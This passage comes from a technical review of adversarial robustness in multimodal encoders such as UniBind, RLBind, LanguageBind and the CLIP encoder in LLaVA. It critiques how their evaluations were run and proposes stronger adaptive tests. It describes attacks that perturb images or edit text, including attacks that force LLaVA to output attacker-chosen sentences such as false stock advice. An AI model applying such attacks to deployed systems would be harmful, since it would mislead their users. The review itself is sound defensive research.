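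The table still gives valid upper bounds. The two checks imply that worst-case accuracy at 8/255 can't exceed the lowest figure in the row for the system with the head. Apart from sampling error, these bounds are 74.5% on LLVIP, 35.4% on ESC-50 and 31.0% on ModelNet40, for which the paper reports 61.5%. The true values may be far lower.

Judging from the results and the training procedure, the most likely explanation is that the test attacks targeted only the frozen encoder, and that the head had learned to recognise and undo their effects. Liao and colleagues generated the training attacks offline, so they could not adapt them to the head as it learned. If they made the test attacks the same way, an attack at 8/255 would resemble the training data most closely, which would explain why accuracy peaks there. If the head relies on traces of an attack, that would also explain the poor clean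 accuracy on ModelNet40 and ESC-50, since clean inputs have no such traces.

LLVIP can be used to check this. It has only two classes, "person" and "background", so an attack that fools the encoder always produces the opposite label. Undefended UniBind gets 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% right at the three budgets. Swapping its answers would therefore give 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%, very close to the head's 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6%. Swapping every answer would lower clean accuracy to 27.1%, so the head would also have to tell attacked inputs from clean ones and swap only the answers for attacked inputs.

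A toy example shows how such a head could work. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 1 for a person and −1 for background, and the classifier uses only its sign. The head reverses the sign of any number beyond ±2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Clean accuracy is 100%. An attack on the encoder that shifts a person's score by 2.5 moves it to −1.5, which the head doesn't correct, so accuracy falls to 0%. A larger shift of 4 moves the score to −3, which the head reverses, so accuracy returns to 100%. The defence looks better against the larger budget, but an attacker with that budget who knows about the head can still stop at −1.5 and always succeed.

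On datasets with more classes, the head can't simply swap two labels, but the attack's direction still contains information about the correct label, as it did for ATAC. Liao and colleagues also measured the cosine between each input's embedding and its correct class centre. On ESC-50, attacks lowered the cosine from 0.28 to 0.05 for undefended UniBind as the budget grew to 8/255. With the cross-entropy head, the cosine rose from 0.45 on clean sounds to 0.53 on attacked ones. An attack meant to defeat the whole system should not move embeddings towards the correct class.

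There is also reason to expect much lower worst-case accuracy, because the head receives only the embedding. If an attacker can change an image of a person until its embedding matches that of a clean background image, any head must give both images the same label. Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA, which forced it to produce chosen sentences at 2/255, suggest that attackers can steer an undefended CLIP encoder quite precisely. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder may not be enough if an attack corrupts its representations too badly.

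An adaptive attack would settle the question and should be easy to run. The head is a small differentiable network, so an attacker can compute gradients through the head and the encoder together, using little more compute than an attack on the encoder alone.

### Did the head preserve clean accuracy?

Liao and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method makes UniBind more robust while preserving or improving clean accuracy. But with cross-entropy, clean accuracy falls by 19.1 points on ImageNet, 23.2 on UCF-101, 30.5 on ESC-50 and 40.8 on ModelNet40. Cross-entropy's largest accuracy gain is 28.2 points, on MSR-VTT.

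The claim fits InfoNCE much better. With InfoNCE and LoRA, clean accuracy on ImageNet is 82.75%, almost the same as before. It rises on six of the other seven datasets and falls on ModelNet40, from 71.8% to 57.7%. But this version is much less robust. Under attack at 8/255, it scores 5.3% on ImageNet, 15.2% on ModelNet40 and 2.9% on ESC-50. The preserved clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracies therefore come from different heads.

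On ImageNet, InfoNCE without LoRA beats cross-entropy on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. It keeps the same 82.75% clean accuracy, compared with 63.8% for cross-entropy, and scores 14.5% at 2/255, compared with 9.3%. Much of cross-entropy's apparent advantage comes from thermal images, point clouds and sounds, the three kinds of data on which its scores fail the checks.

The tests of different head sizes and LoRA ranks obscure this trade-off further, because they average clean accuracy with accuracy at the three attack budgets. On ESC-50, cross-entropy with rank-8 LoRA gets 21.35%, the mean of 70.5% on clean sounds and 8.5%, 4.1% and 2.3% under attack. Undefended UniBind averages 20.75%. Liao and colleagues recommend rank 8 as a robust default, but on these sounds it adds almost no robustness, even against attacks that probably don't account for the head.

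### Later models and defences

*RLBind* (2025), which proposes a defence for LanguageBind, names this benchmark as the most closely related work. Newer encoders will need the same kind of test. *EBind* (Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) combines images, text, video, audio and 3D data in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and reports that it can outperform models 4 to 17 times its size. Its abstract describes 13 evaluations and mentions no attacks. LanguageBind fell from 94.7% to 10.9% on ESC-50, which is a reason not to infer robustness from results like EBind's.

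## Is accuracy still zero-shot after training on the test dataset's labels?

Accuracy on a dataset is supervised, not zero-shot, once an encoder has trained on that dataset's labels, even if it still classifies by comparing inputs with class names. In *RLBind*, Yuhong Lu claims to make LanguageBind more robust "without sacrificing generalization", but the method's second training stage uses labels from all four datasets on which Lu tests it. RLBind clearly makes LanguageBind's image encoder more robust on ImageNet, though nobody has published its accuracy on datasets it didn't train on.

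### How RLBind trains an encoder

RLBind fine-tunes LanguageBind's encoders in two stages and leaves its text encoder frozen.

Stage 1 applies FARE, which needs no labels, to each kind of data separately. Lu trained one version against attacks at 2/255 and another at 4/255. They become RLBind2 and RLBind4 after stage 2.

Stage 2 brings in the labels. Let $e$ be the embedding of a clean input, $e'$ the embedding of its attacked version, $y$ the label, and $t_c$ the text embedding of class $c$, out of $C$ classes. The loss in the main experiments is

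$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(e,y)+L_{\text{CE}}(e',y)+\lambda\,\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(e\cdot t_c-e'\cdot t_c\big)^2.$$

The first two terms are cross-entropy on the clean and the attacked input. The third, the alignment term, penalizes any difference between their similarity scores. If a clean photograph of a dog scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", and the attacked version scores 0.5 and 0.6, the average squared difference in this term is 0.16. It would be zero if both versions wrongly scored 0.2 for "dog" and 0.9 for "cat", so only the first two terms penalize wrong answers. PMG-AFT's $\beta$ term is similar but compares probabilities.

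FARE keeps the encoder close to the original LanguageBind only in stage 1. The stage 2 loss constrains only the similarities to the tuning dataset's own class names. Schlarmann and colleagues criticized TeCoA for the same thing, and Lu repeats the criticism, blaming TeCoA's "supervised, domain-specific fine-tuning" for its loss of generality. Stage 2 is also supervised and domain-specific. It may do less harm than TeCoA because it starts from a FARE encoder, trains for one epoch and changes the weights only through small LoRA corrections, but this needs testing.

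### Results on the four tuning datasets

Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean inputs, then under APGD at 2/255 and 4/255.

| Encoder | Images (ImageNet) | Audio (ESC-50) | Thermal (LLVIP) | Video (MSR-VTT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | 74.07, 9.12, 2.84 | 94.75, 19.45, 14.25 | 81.66, 23.86, 21.22 | 42.74, 1.21, 0.13 |
| Stage 1 at 2/255 | 70.57, 42.49, 15.72 | 88.25, 38.50, 17.25 | 68.55, 48.68, 48.43 | 39.60, 18.49, 12.43 |
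| Stage 1 at 4/255 | 75.98, 38.14, 21.07 | 83.75, 26.25, 14.50 | 62.52, 48.97, 48.81 | 32.10, 26.81, 23.83 |
| RLBind2 | 75.43, 56.76, 28.49 | 88.50, 41.25, 18.00 | 90.00, 90.00, 90.00 | 45.26, 31.58, 24.74 |
| RLBind4 | 77.39, 51.62, 33.02 | 92.50, 34.25, 18.00 | 85.00, 85.00, 85.00 | 51.58, 38.95, 32.63 |

On images, RLBind4 beats LanguageBind by 3.3 points on clean inputs and by 30.2 points under attack at 4/255. On audio, clean accuracy is lower than LanguageBind's by 6.3 points for RLBind2 and 2.3 points for RLBind4, contrary to the claim in the abstract that RLBind consistently outperforms LanguageBind in both clean accuracy and robustness.

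The audio gain at 4/255 is also doubtful. It is only 3.75 points, less than two standard errors if the test had 400 clips. Lu measured 14.25% accuracy for undefended LanguageBind, but Liao and colleagues measured 4.1% on the same dataset at the same budget with the full AutoAttack. The stronger attack seems to lower the undefended encoder's accuracy by another ten points, and it might lower the defended encoder's by as much.

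On LLVIP's thermal images, stage 1 lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 or 19.1 points, and accuracy under attack stays between 48.4% and 49.0% whatever the budget. *LanguageBind* divides LLVIP into 7,622 "background" and 7,954 "person" crops, so always answering "background" would score 48.9%. The stage-1 encoders probably do almost that under attack, as defended CLIP encoders do on PCAM. If they also get every clean background crop right, the version trained at 4/255 recognizes only about 27% of the people in clean crops. Its 27.6-point robustness gain over LanguageBind at 4/255 would then be meaningless.

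### How much of the gain comes from the labels?

Lu removed parts of the stage-2 loss one at a time and tested the results on ImageNet:

| Stage-2 loss | RLBind2: clean, 2/255, 4/255 | RLBind4: clean, 2/255, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (stage 1 only) | 70.57, 42.49, 15.72 | 75.98, 38.14, 21.07 |
| Cross-entropy on clean inputs | 79.84, 26.66, 13.12 | 80.20, 40.20, 14.97 |
| Cross-entropy on clean and attacked inputs | 74.80, 56.12, 27.57 | 76.86, 49.48, 32.58 |
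| The same plus alignment | 75.43, 56.76, 28.49 | 77.39, 51.62, 33.02 |

For RLBind2, the two cross-entropy terms provide 13.6 of the 14.3 points that stage 2 adds at 2/255, and 11.9 of the 12.8 points at 4/255. The alignment term adds 0.6 points both on clean images and at 2/255, and 0.9 points at 4/255. Its largest contribution in the table is 2.1 points, for RLBind4 at 2/255. On these numbers, alignment is a small refinement of supervised adversarial training, although Lu concludes that it is pivotal in easing the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

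Even that small gain depends on the similarity measure. Lu tried six ways of scoring an embedding against a class text, including the cosine, a learned matrix and a small neural network. Only the dot product improved on having no alignment term. The other five gave lower clean and robust accuracy for both RLBind2 and RLBind4, and RLBind4 with the neural network fell as low as 11.6% on clean images.

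As the second row of the table shows, training on ImageNet's labels without attacks raises clean accuracy to about 80%, six points above LanguageBind. RLBind2 scores 4.4 points below the encoder trained without attacks, and RLBind4 scores 2.8 points below it. Gaining robustness therefore still reduces clean accuracy, but the loss doesn't appear in the main results because they compare a classifier trained on the labels with one that wasn't.

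(The image baseline may have a problem of its own. Stage 1 at 4/255 scores 1.9 points above the undefended encoder on clean images, although FARE only teaches an encoder to reproduce the original's embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE encoders both lost clean accuracy on ImageNet. Different prompts or test images for the baseline could explain the rise, and would make RLBind's similar-sized clean gains uncertain too.)

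TeCoA is a fairer comparison for RLBind because it also trains on labels. Lu compares RLBind only with LanguageBind and FARE, but Schlarmann and colleagues tested TeCoA on ImageNet with an encoder of the same size. TeCoA-2 beat the LoRA version of RLBind2 by 4.8 points on clean images, 5.5 at 2/255 and 8.8 at 4/255. When Lu retrained all of the encoder's weights instead, RLBind2 reached 84.0%, 66.3% and 37.4%, slightly better than TeCoA-2. The starting encoders and training lengths differ, so neither comparison shows which method is better. But TeCoA-2 lost 13 points of clean accuracy on held-out datasets, so a model can get ImageNet scores like RLBind's and still lose much of its accuracy on other datasets.

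The heads that Liao and colleagues added to UniBind show the effect of labels more clearly. The team describes its clean results as zero-shot too, but trained each head on inputs from the dataset they tested it on. On MSR-VTT, a head trained without labels to match clean embeddings raised UniBind's clean accuracy by 3.3 points, and one trained with cross-entropy on the labels raised it by 28.2. Both heads use the same frozen encoder, so the 25-point difference can't come from a better encoder. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address generalization to out-of-domain data.

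### Degrees of exposure

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* uses zero-shot transfer to measure how well a model learns tasks, rather than the quality of its features. A score gradually stops measuring this ability as the model trains on more of the test dataset.

The mildest form of exposure to a test dataset is training on its class names. LanguageBind's developers collected its training videos with 100,000 search terms, drawn partly from ImageNet's labels and MSR-VTT's text, so even the undefended baseline has had some exposure. A stronger form is training on a dataset's inputs without its labels. FARE was trained this way on ImageNet, and ImageBind on LLVIP's pairs of ordinary and thermal pictures. *ImageBind* calls the resulting ability to classify thermal images by text "emergent zero-shot", because no text accompanied the thermal images in training.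 RLBind was trained on inputs together with their labels, which no common use of "zero-shot" covers.

*UniBind* clearly separates zero-shot from fine-tuned accuracy by reporting both for the same datasets. For audio, it tests the zero-shot setting on the whole dataset and the fine-tuned setting only on the part not used for training. RLBind's results belong in the fine-tuned category, and LanguageBind's in the zero-shot category.

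### Ninety per cent of how many images?

RLBind2 scores exactly 90.00% on thermal images at every budget, and RLBind4 exactly 85.00%, probably because the test set is tiny. Lu evaluated the stage-1 encoders on the full test sets, but for stage 2 "sample 10 examples per class (or all if fewer)", citing limited batch size and fair evaluation. It is unclear whether this sampling applies to the training or test data, since batch size usually concerns training and evaluation concerns testing. If it applies to the test data, LLVIP's two classes give 20 images, and the models classified 18 and 17 of them correctly.

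The other scores support this reading. All six of RLBind's video accuracies correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 190, which would be very unlikely with a test set of another size. ESC-50 has 40 clips per class, and Lu set aside a fifth of them for testing, or 8 per class. Since that is fewer than ten, the "all if fewer" rule keeps all 8, giving 400 clips in total, and every RLBind audio score is a multiple of 1/400. On ImageNet, the same rule gives 10,000 images, so the image results are precise to about half a point. It is unclear whether Lu also limited stage-2 training to ten examples per class.

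The usual standard error works poorly for 18 out of 20. It gives a 95% interval of 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores on 10 to 100 items. For $k$ correct answers on $n$ independent inputs, the formula in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) simplifies to

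$$\frac{k+z^2/2\ \pm\ z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+z^2/4}}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The interval is 70% to 97% for RLBind2 and 64% to 95% for RLBind4. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval for RLBind2 is slightly wider, at 68% to 99%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes Clopper–Pearson intervals as often conservative.

LanguageBind's clean accuracy of 81.66% lies inside all of these intervals, so the thermal results don't show that RLBind improved clean accuracy. They do show higher accuracy under this attack, since even 64% is far above LanguageBind's 21.22% at 4/255. Always giving the same answer would get only 10 of the 20 right, so it can't explain the scores.

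The unchanged accuracy from 0 to 4/255 is only limited evidence of robustness. RLBind2 classified 18 clean images correctly, and the attack changed none of those answers. By the same Wilson formula, the true share of correct answers lost to the attack could be as high as 18%. The attack may also have been weak, since Lu doesn't specify which loss APGD used, and the DLR loss doesn't work with two classes.

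Twenty images are almost useless for comparing two defences, since RLBind2's five-point lead over RLBind4 amounts to one image. *Performance metrics in machine learning* recommends comparing two classifiers on the same test set with McNemar's test, which counts only the inputs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. The exact version of the test needs at least six such inputs to reach the usual 5% significance level, even if they all favour the same classifier. On 20 images, one defence would therefore have to lead by at least 30 points for the difference to be significant.

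### An experiment that would test the claim

The cheapest test needs no training. Anyone with RLBind's encoders could run them on datasets that neither stage used, next to LanguageBind and the stage-1 encoders. *LanguageBind* already gives undefended accuracies for suitable thermal, audio and video datasets:

| Data | Tuning dataset | Held-out dataset | LanguageBind's clean accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|
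| Thermal | LLVIP | FLIR v1 (4 classes) | 82.9% |
| Thermal | LLVIP | FLIR v2 (12 classes) | 48.0% |
| Audio | ESC-50 | VGGSound | 38.6% |
| Video | MSR-VTT | Kinetics-400 | 64.0% |

For images, ten of Schlarmann and colleagues' 13 held-out datasets would be suitable for measuring zero-shot accuracy. The exceptions are PCAM, on which CLIP's accuracy is near chance, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which share ImageNet's classes.

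FLIR is a demanding test for an encoder tuned on LLVIP. According to *ThermEval* (2026), FLIR shows urban roads, while LLVIP shows streets from above. FLIR v1 also has bicycles, cars and dogs as classes, as well as people. Stage 2 on LLVIP teaches an encoder only to separate people from everything else, so the encoder could easily stop distinguishing cars from dogs. AutoAttack's targeted loss needs at least four classes, so it can be used on FLIR v1 but not on LLVIP, which has two.

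A fuller experiment would train five encoders for each kind of data and test them all on the same inputs, both from the tuning dataset and from the held-out ones:

1. LanguageBind without further training;
2. LanguageBind fine-tuned on clean inputs and their labels;
3. the stage-1 encoder;
4. the stage-1 encoder after cross-entropy training on clean and attacked inputs;
5. the full RLBind encoder.

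Each clean test should use the full test set. Each adversarial test should use at least 1,000 inputs and, where the number of classes allows it, all of AutoAttack. This is feasible, since Lu reports that a full set of experiments took about three days of training on eight virtual GPUs.

RLBind's claim would hold if the fifth encoder matched LanguageBind's clean accuracy on the held-out datasets and was more robust there than the stage-1 encoder. If it did better only on the tuning datasets and had lower clean accuracy than the stage-1 encoder elsewhere, stage 2 would have the same tradeoff as TeCoA. The difference between the fourth and fifth encoders would show the effect of the alignment term alone. Because that term uses no labels, it might add more on new datasets than the point or two it adds on ImageNet.

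## Does robust classification carry over to text input, retrieval and captioning?

All the accuracies so far come from choosing one class name from a list. People also use these encoders to search photographs, give language models image input and generate images from prompts. Defences that rank high in robust classification also tend to rank high in image search under attack. The classification ranking predicts robustness in captioning much less reliably, and it does not predict robustness to attacks on text at all.

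Retrieval uses the same cosine similarities as classification, but has to pick one caption out of thousands, many of them similar. LLaVA, which writes captions and answers questions, converts the encoder's visual tokens (vectors for patches of the image) into input for a language model instead of comparing cosine similarities. A change to the image that leaves every class score unchanged can therefore still make the caption wrong. Where users type the text, an attacker can alter that too, and a robust image encoder doesn't prevent this.

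### Finding the caption for an attacked image

In retrieval, recall@1 is the share of queries for which the top result is correct. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on web images with captions, then used COCO photographs as queries to find the matching captions. They attacked the photographs with PGD at 2/255 and tested the same encoders on their 16 classification datasets.

| Encoder | Classification under attack | Recall@1, clean | Recall@1, attacked |
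|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 53.2% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 25.9% | 41.3% | 21.9% |
| FARE | 30.1% | 45.0% | 25.7% |
| PMG-AFT | 32.5% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| AGFT | 33.9% | 45.8% | 29.8% |
| TRAG | 35.1% | 49.2% | 31.0% |

The defences shown rank in the same order in both attacked columns. Among all eight defences tested, only two pairs of neighbours swap places. Two other image-text models are also vulnerable without a defence. Under attack, CoCa falls from 62.9% to 3.3% and SigLIP from 63.9% to 0.5%, so the weakness isn't limited to CLIP.

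Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce retrieval recall more than it reduces clean classification accuracy. On COCO, Wang, Xie and colleagues measured recall@1 of 56.4% for the original ViT-L/14, 45.9% for FARE-4 and 32.9% for TeCoA-4. TeCoA-4 keeps 58% of CLIP's recall but 74% of its accuracy on Schlarmann and colleagues' held-out datasets. FARE-4 keeps slightly more than 80% of both. Wang, Xie and colleagues also measured recall@1 of 68.4% for Delta-CLIP, but they didn't test retrieval under attack.

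Nie and colleagues report recall@1 of 79.7% for R-Adapt⁺ and 77.8% for FARE on Flickr30k, another captioned collection, under attack at 2/255. These retrieval results need caution because Wang, Xie and colleagues measured almost the same recall, 77.6%, for FARE-4 on unaltered Flickr30k images. The attack seems not to have lowered FARE's recall, so it may well have been computed on the undefended CLIP, as seemed likely for Nie and colleagues' classification results.

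### Captions and answers from LLaVA

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B with TeCoA and FARE encoders, without retraining the rest of the model. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions for the same picture. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, and its scores can exceed 100 because it isn't a percentage. VQAv2 contains general questions about pictures, and TextVQA contains questions about writing in them.

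| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions at 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 37.1% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 24.1% | 75.9 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 31.9% | 80.8 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 20.7% | 72.2 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 27.6% | 76.3 |

Robustness rankings from classification don't fully carry over to captioning and question answering. At an attack budget of 4/255, FARE-2 trails TeCoA-2 by 6.5 points on the held-out classification datasets, but inside LLaVA it is slightly ahead on all four captioning and question-answering datasets that the team attacked. FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 are level in classification at that budget, but FARE-4's captions score 5.6 points higher.

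The robust encoders lose more accuracy on reading text in images than on general recognition. FARE-4 keeps 92% of CLIP's accuracy on VQAv2 but only 74% on TextVQA, while TeCoA-4 keeps 85% and 56%, respectively. Nie and colleagues found that FARE's first layer suppresses fine detail, which could explain why FARE has difficulty with small letters.

POPE tests for hallucination by asking whether an object is in an unaltered picture. The F1 score in the table combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions, so a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7. TeCoA-4 scores 72.2, only 5.5 points above that, which a user could not have predicted from any of the classification averages. The original CLIP scores 17.8 points above the always-"yes" score, and FARE-4 scores 9.6 points above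 it.

The attacks in this experiment targeted the whole of LLaVA, including the defended encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA with FARE-2 on adversarial images they had made to attack LLaVA with the original CLIP. It scored 115.5 on COCO, no worse than on clean images, whereas the direct attack with the same perturbation budget had reduced its score to 31.0.

### Staying near the original matters more for captions

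Cui and colleagues repeated the replacement in 2026 with seven defended ViT-L/14 encoders, all trained on ImageNet at 2/255. The table sorts the encoders by how far their embeddings drift from the originals. The team measured this drift on the smaller ViT-B/32, so the order is only a rough guide for ViT-L/14. The attacked captions come from a multi-stage attack at 2/255, like the one Schlarmann and colleagues used.

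| Encoder | Drift | Classification under attack | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.161 | 45.0% | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 0.172 | 45.4% | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 49.5% | 116.2 | 73.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 43.4% | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 40.0% | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 46.8% | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.663 | 40.3% | 100.1 | 42.1 |

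AGFT beats FARE in robust classification by 1.8 points, but its captions under attack score only slightly more than half as high as FARE's. Drift was a poor predictor of classification accuracy, but it clearly separates the captioning results. The three encoders with the least drift all score above 115 on clean images and above 70 under attack, while the others score far lower. This makes sense because LLaVA's language model was trained on the original encoder's vectors and was not retrained on the new ones.

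Changes in vector length, which Schlarmann and colleagues had warned about, don't seem to be the main problem. TRAG matches FARE in captioning even though its penalty constrains length no more than TeCoA does.

Models can also rank differently in captioning and question answering. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* reports that, at 8/255, FARE's average caption score is 6.2 higher than TeCoA's, but its question-answering score is 0.8 points lower.

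Scores from different attacks are even less comparable here than in classification. A captioning attack raises the language model's loss on a reference caption. If the attack uses only one reference, the model may still produce a caption that matches another. In Cui and colleagues' tests, FARE scores 92.5 on COCO against a single APGD attack and 70.1 against the several-stage attack. On VQAv2, FARE scores lower against the single attack (48.1%) than against the several-stage one (50.7%), which is supposed to be stronger.

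### Retraining LLaVA around a robust encoder

Replacing only the encoder favours defences that stay close to CLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, instead retrained LLaVA with each encoder so that the language model could adapt. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are large encoders trained on attacked web images and their captions. Only AdvXL-H then had further adversarial training on ImageNet.

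| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions at 8/255 | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (L/14) | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| FARE-4 (L/14) | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% |
| Robust ImageNet classifier (B/16) | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% |
| AdvXL-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (L/14) | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% |

The clearest evidence in the table comes from comparing AdvXL-H with AdvXLCLIP-H, where training on ImageNet's labels halved accuracy on TextVQA even though LLaVA could adapt to the new vectors. The robust ImageNet classifier does worst on clean images. Malik and colleagues conclude that robustness learned from images alone doesn't transfer to language tasks, but that classifier is also much smaller than the other encoders, so the comparison can't separate the effect of image-only training from that of size.

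They also propose a test that needs less compute than training LLaVA. It fits a linear map from a robust encoder's output to CLIP's embeddings, then measures zero-shot accuracy under attack through that map. The encoders with web pretraining did well on this test and the ImageNet classifiers did poorly, and the same pattern later appeared in LLaVA. This shows that the test can distinguish these two groups, but not that it can rank similar encoders.

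Wang, Xie and colleagues likewise trained LLaVA with Delta-CLIP as its image encoder. The resulting model scored 120.1 on clean COCO images, compared with 121.7 for the original CLIP. Under attacks of size 4/255, it scored 100.1, compared with 52.8 for FARE-4. Part of the lead over FARE-4 may come from retraining LLaVA, which wasn't done for the FARE version.

Both teams then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images. This ruined the model when its image encoder was ordinary CLIP but helped when the encoder was robust, mainly against strong attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues' most heavily trained version answered 52.4% of VQAv2 questions correctly under attacks of strength 8/255, up from 41.1%, but its caption score on clean images fell from 120.1 to 108.6.

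### Can an attacker dictate the output?

A caption chosen by an attacker is more dangerous than one that is just wrong. Schlarmann and colleagues used a 10,000-step attack to try to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as false stock-market advice, with 25 images per sentence. The attack always succeeded when LLaVA used the original CLIP. With the robust encoders, it never succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, it succeeded in 3.3% of attempts against TeCoA-2 and 2.0% against FARE-2, and never against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4.

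Attacks succeed more often at larger budgets. At 16/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues found success rates of 65.0% against FARE-4 and 26.7% against TeCoA-4, from 60 attempts each. Attacks would succeed even less often against a model that ignored the image, so the researchers also scored the captions that LLaVA produced during these attacks. At 4/255, where no attack succeeded against either encoder, the captions scored 80.4 with FARE-4 and 65.2 with TeCoA-4. The success rate has the same flaw as robust accuracy on PCAM, where a model that always gives the same answer looks robust.

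The number of attack steps may also matter. At 8/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 steps and succeeded in 1.7% of attempts against FARE-4. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps and report that attacks at this budget largely succeed. They had retrained both FARE-4 and LLaVA for larger images, so the extra steps may not fully explain the difference.

### Attacks that edit the text

FARE and TeCoA leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this on AG-News, a set of news items on four topics. They reversed the usual procedure, embedding one picture per topic and assigning each text to the picture with the highest cosine similarity. Changing a single character in each text lowered the original CLIP's accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. With a FARE image encoder, accuracy after the change was 44.5%,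 so the robust image encoder gave no protection against changes to the text.

A text attack is limited by the number of character edits it can make. The Levenshtein distance $d(S,S')$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn text $S$ into $S'$, and the attacker may use any $S'$ within distance $k$ of $S$. One edit can change the meaning, as when "bear" becomes "beer", and an encoder's output should reflect that change. For retrieval and image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore forbid edits that create new English words.

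Their defence, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to the text encoder $\psi$:

$$\min_\psi\sum_i\ \max_{d(S_i,S_i')\le k}\|\psi(S_i')-\psi_{\text{Org}}(S_i)\|_2^2$$

PGD can't search for $S'$, because a text can't change by a fraction of a letter. LEAF's training attack makes each edit by trial:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the text, try a space at each, and keep the position that raises the loss most.
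2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the worst one.

This takes 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences. Charmer, the stronger attack the team uses for testing, takes 118 seconds, and training with it gave almost the same robustness.

Unlike a pixel budget, a text budget allows a countable number of attacks. A sentence of 50 characters has 101 places for an edit, counting the gaps between characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that makes about 10,000 one-edit versions, and a tester could encode them all to get the exact robust accuracy. Charmer checks only the most promising ones, so its results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. Two edits give about 100 million versions, which is too many to check in practice.

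The next table compares the original encoders with robust ones. The retrieval test uses a text query to find a COCO image, and the attacker tries to make the query resemble an unrelated sentence. The image generation test uses LEAF's text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL. CLIPScore measures how well the generated picture matches the unedited prompt.

| Test | Encoders | No edits | 1 edit | 2 edits |
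|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News accuracy | Original | 74.4% | 44.7% | – |
| | FARE and LEAF | 78.0% | 63.2% | – |
| COCO recall@1 | Original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| | FARE and LEAF | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| CLIPScore | Original | 31.9 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| | LEAF | 31.8 | 29.4 | 27.1 |

LEAF loses little clean performance in these tests, but only because training also forbade edits that create new words. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 72.6% with that rule and to 65.5% without it, though removing the rule raised accuracy on AG-News after one edit to 66.3%. An encoder that learns to treat "bear" and "beer" alike can't tell them apart as class names, and the team found that training without the rule moved the embeddings of class names closer together.

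### Changing both sides, or matching something unrelated

An encoder pair can pass separate image and text tests and still fail when an attacker changes both inputs. Suppose the right caption leads by 0.05 in cosine similarity, and an attacker can reduce that lead by 0.03 through either the image or the text. Neither attack succeeds alone, but together they could remove 0.06, which is more than the lead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study joint attacks.

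Cui and colleagues tested defences that leave the text encoder unchanged against attacks on images, text and both. They averaged recall@1 and recall@10 for retrieving captions on Flickr30k. FARE scores 87.8% on clean inputs, 68.7% under the image attack at 2/255 and 53.2% under BERT-Attack, which replaces words. Attacking the image and the text independently lowers the score to 33.5%. A method that coordinates the two attacks lowers it only to 55.4%, although coordination should make an attack stronger. If both methods had the same budgets, the coordinated attack was far from the worst case.

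Class accuracy also doesn't capture attacks, sometimes called adversarial illusions, that align an input with something unrelated in another modality. An attacker picks a target, such as a sentence or a sound, and changes an image until its embedding is close to the target's. Suppose a dog photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat", and an attack raises its cosine with "a red car for sale" from 0.05 to 0.60 without changing the other two. A classifier that chooses only between "dog" and "cat" still labels the photograph correctly, so the image counts as robust even though a search for red cars now returns it.

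The retrieval attack on LEAF is a version of this within text. For a bind-style encoder, a tester could choose unrelated targets in each kind of data, perturb inputs towards them, and report how often the target outranks the true match.

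## How can the accuracies be combined to choose a defence?

The best defence depends on how often attackers alter the inputs. If they alter a share $p$ of them, a system with clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ has an expected accuracy of $(1-p)C+pR$. This is the most useful joint score because the user must state $p$ to calculate it, whereas a plain average or a harmonic mean leaves $p$ implicit.

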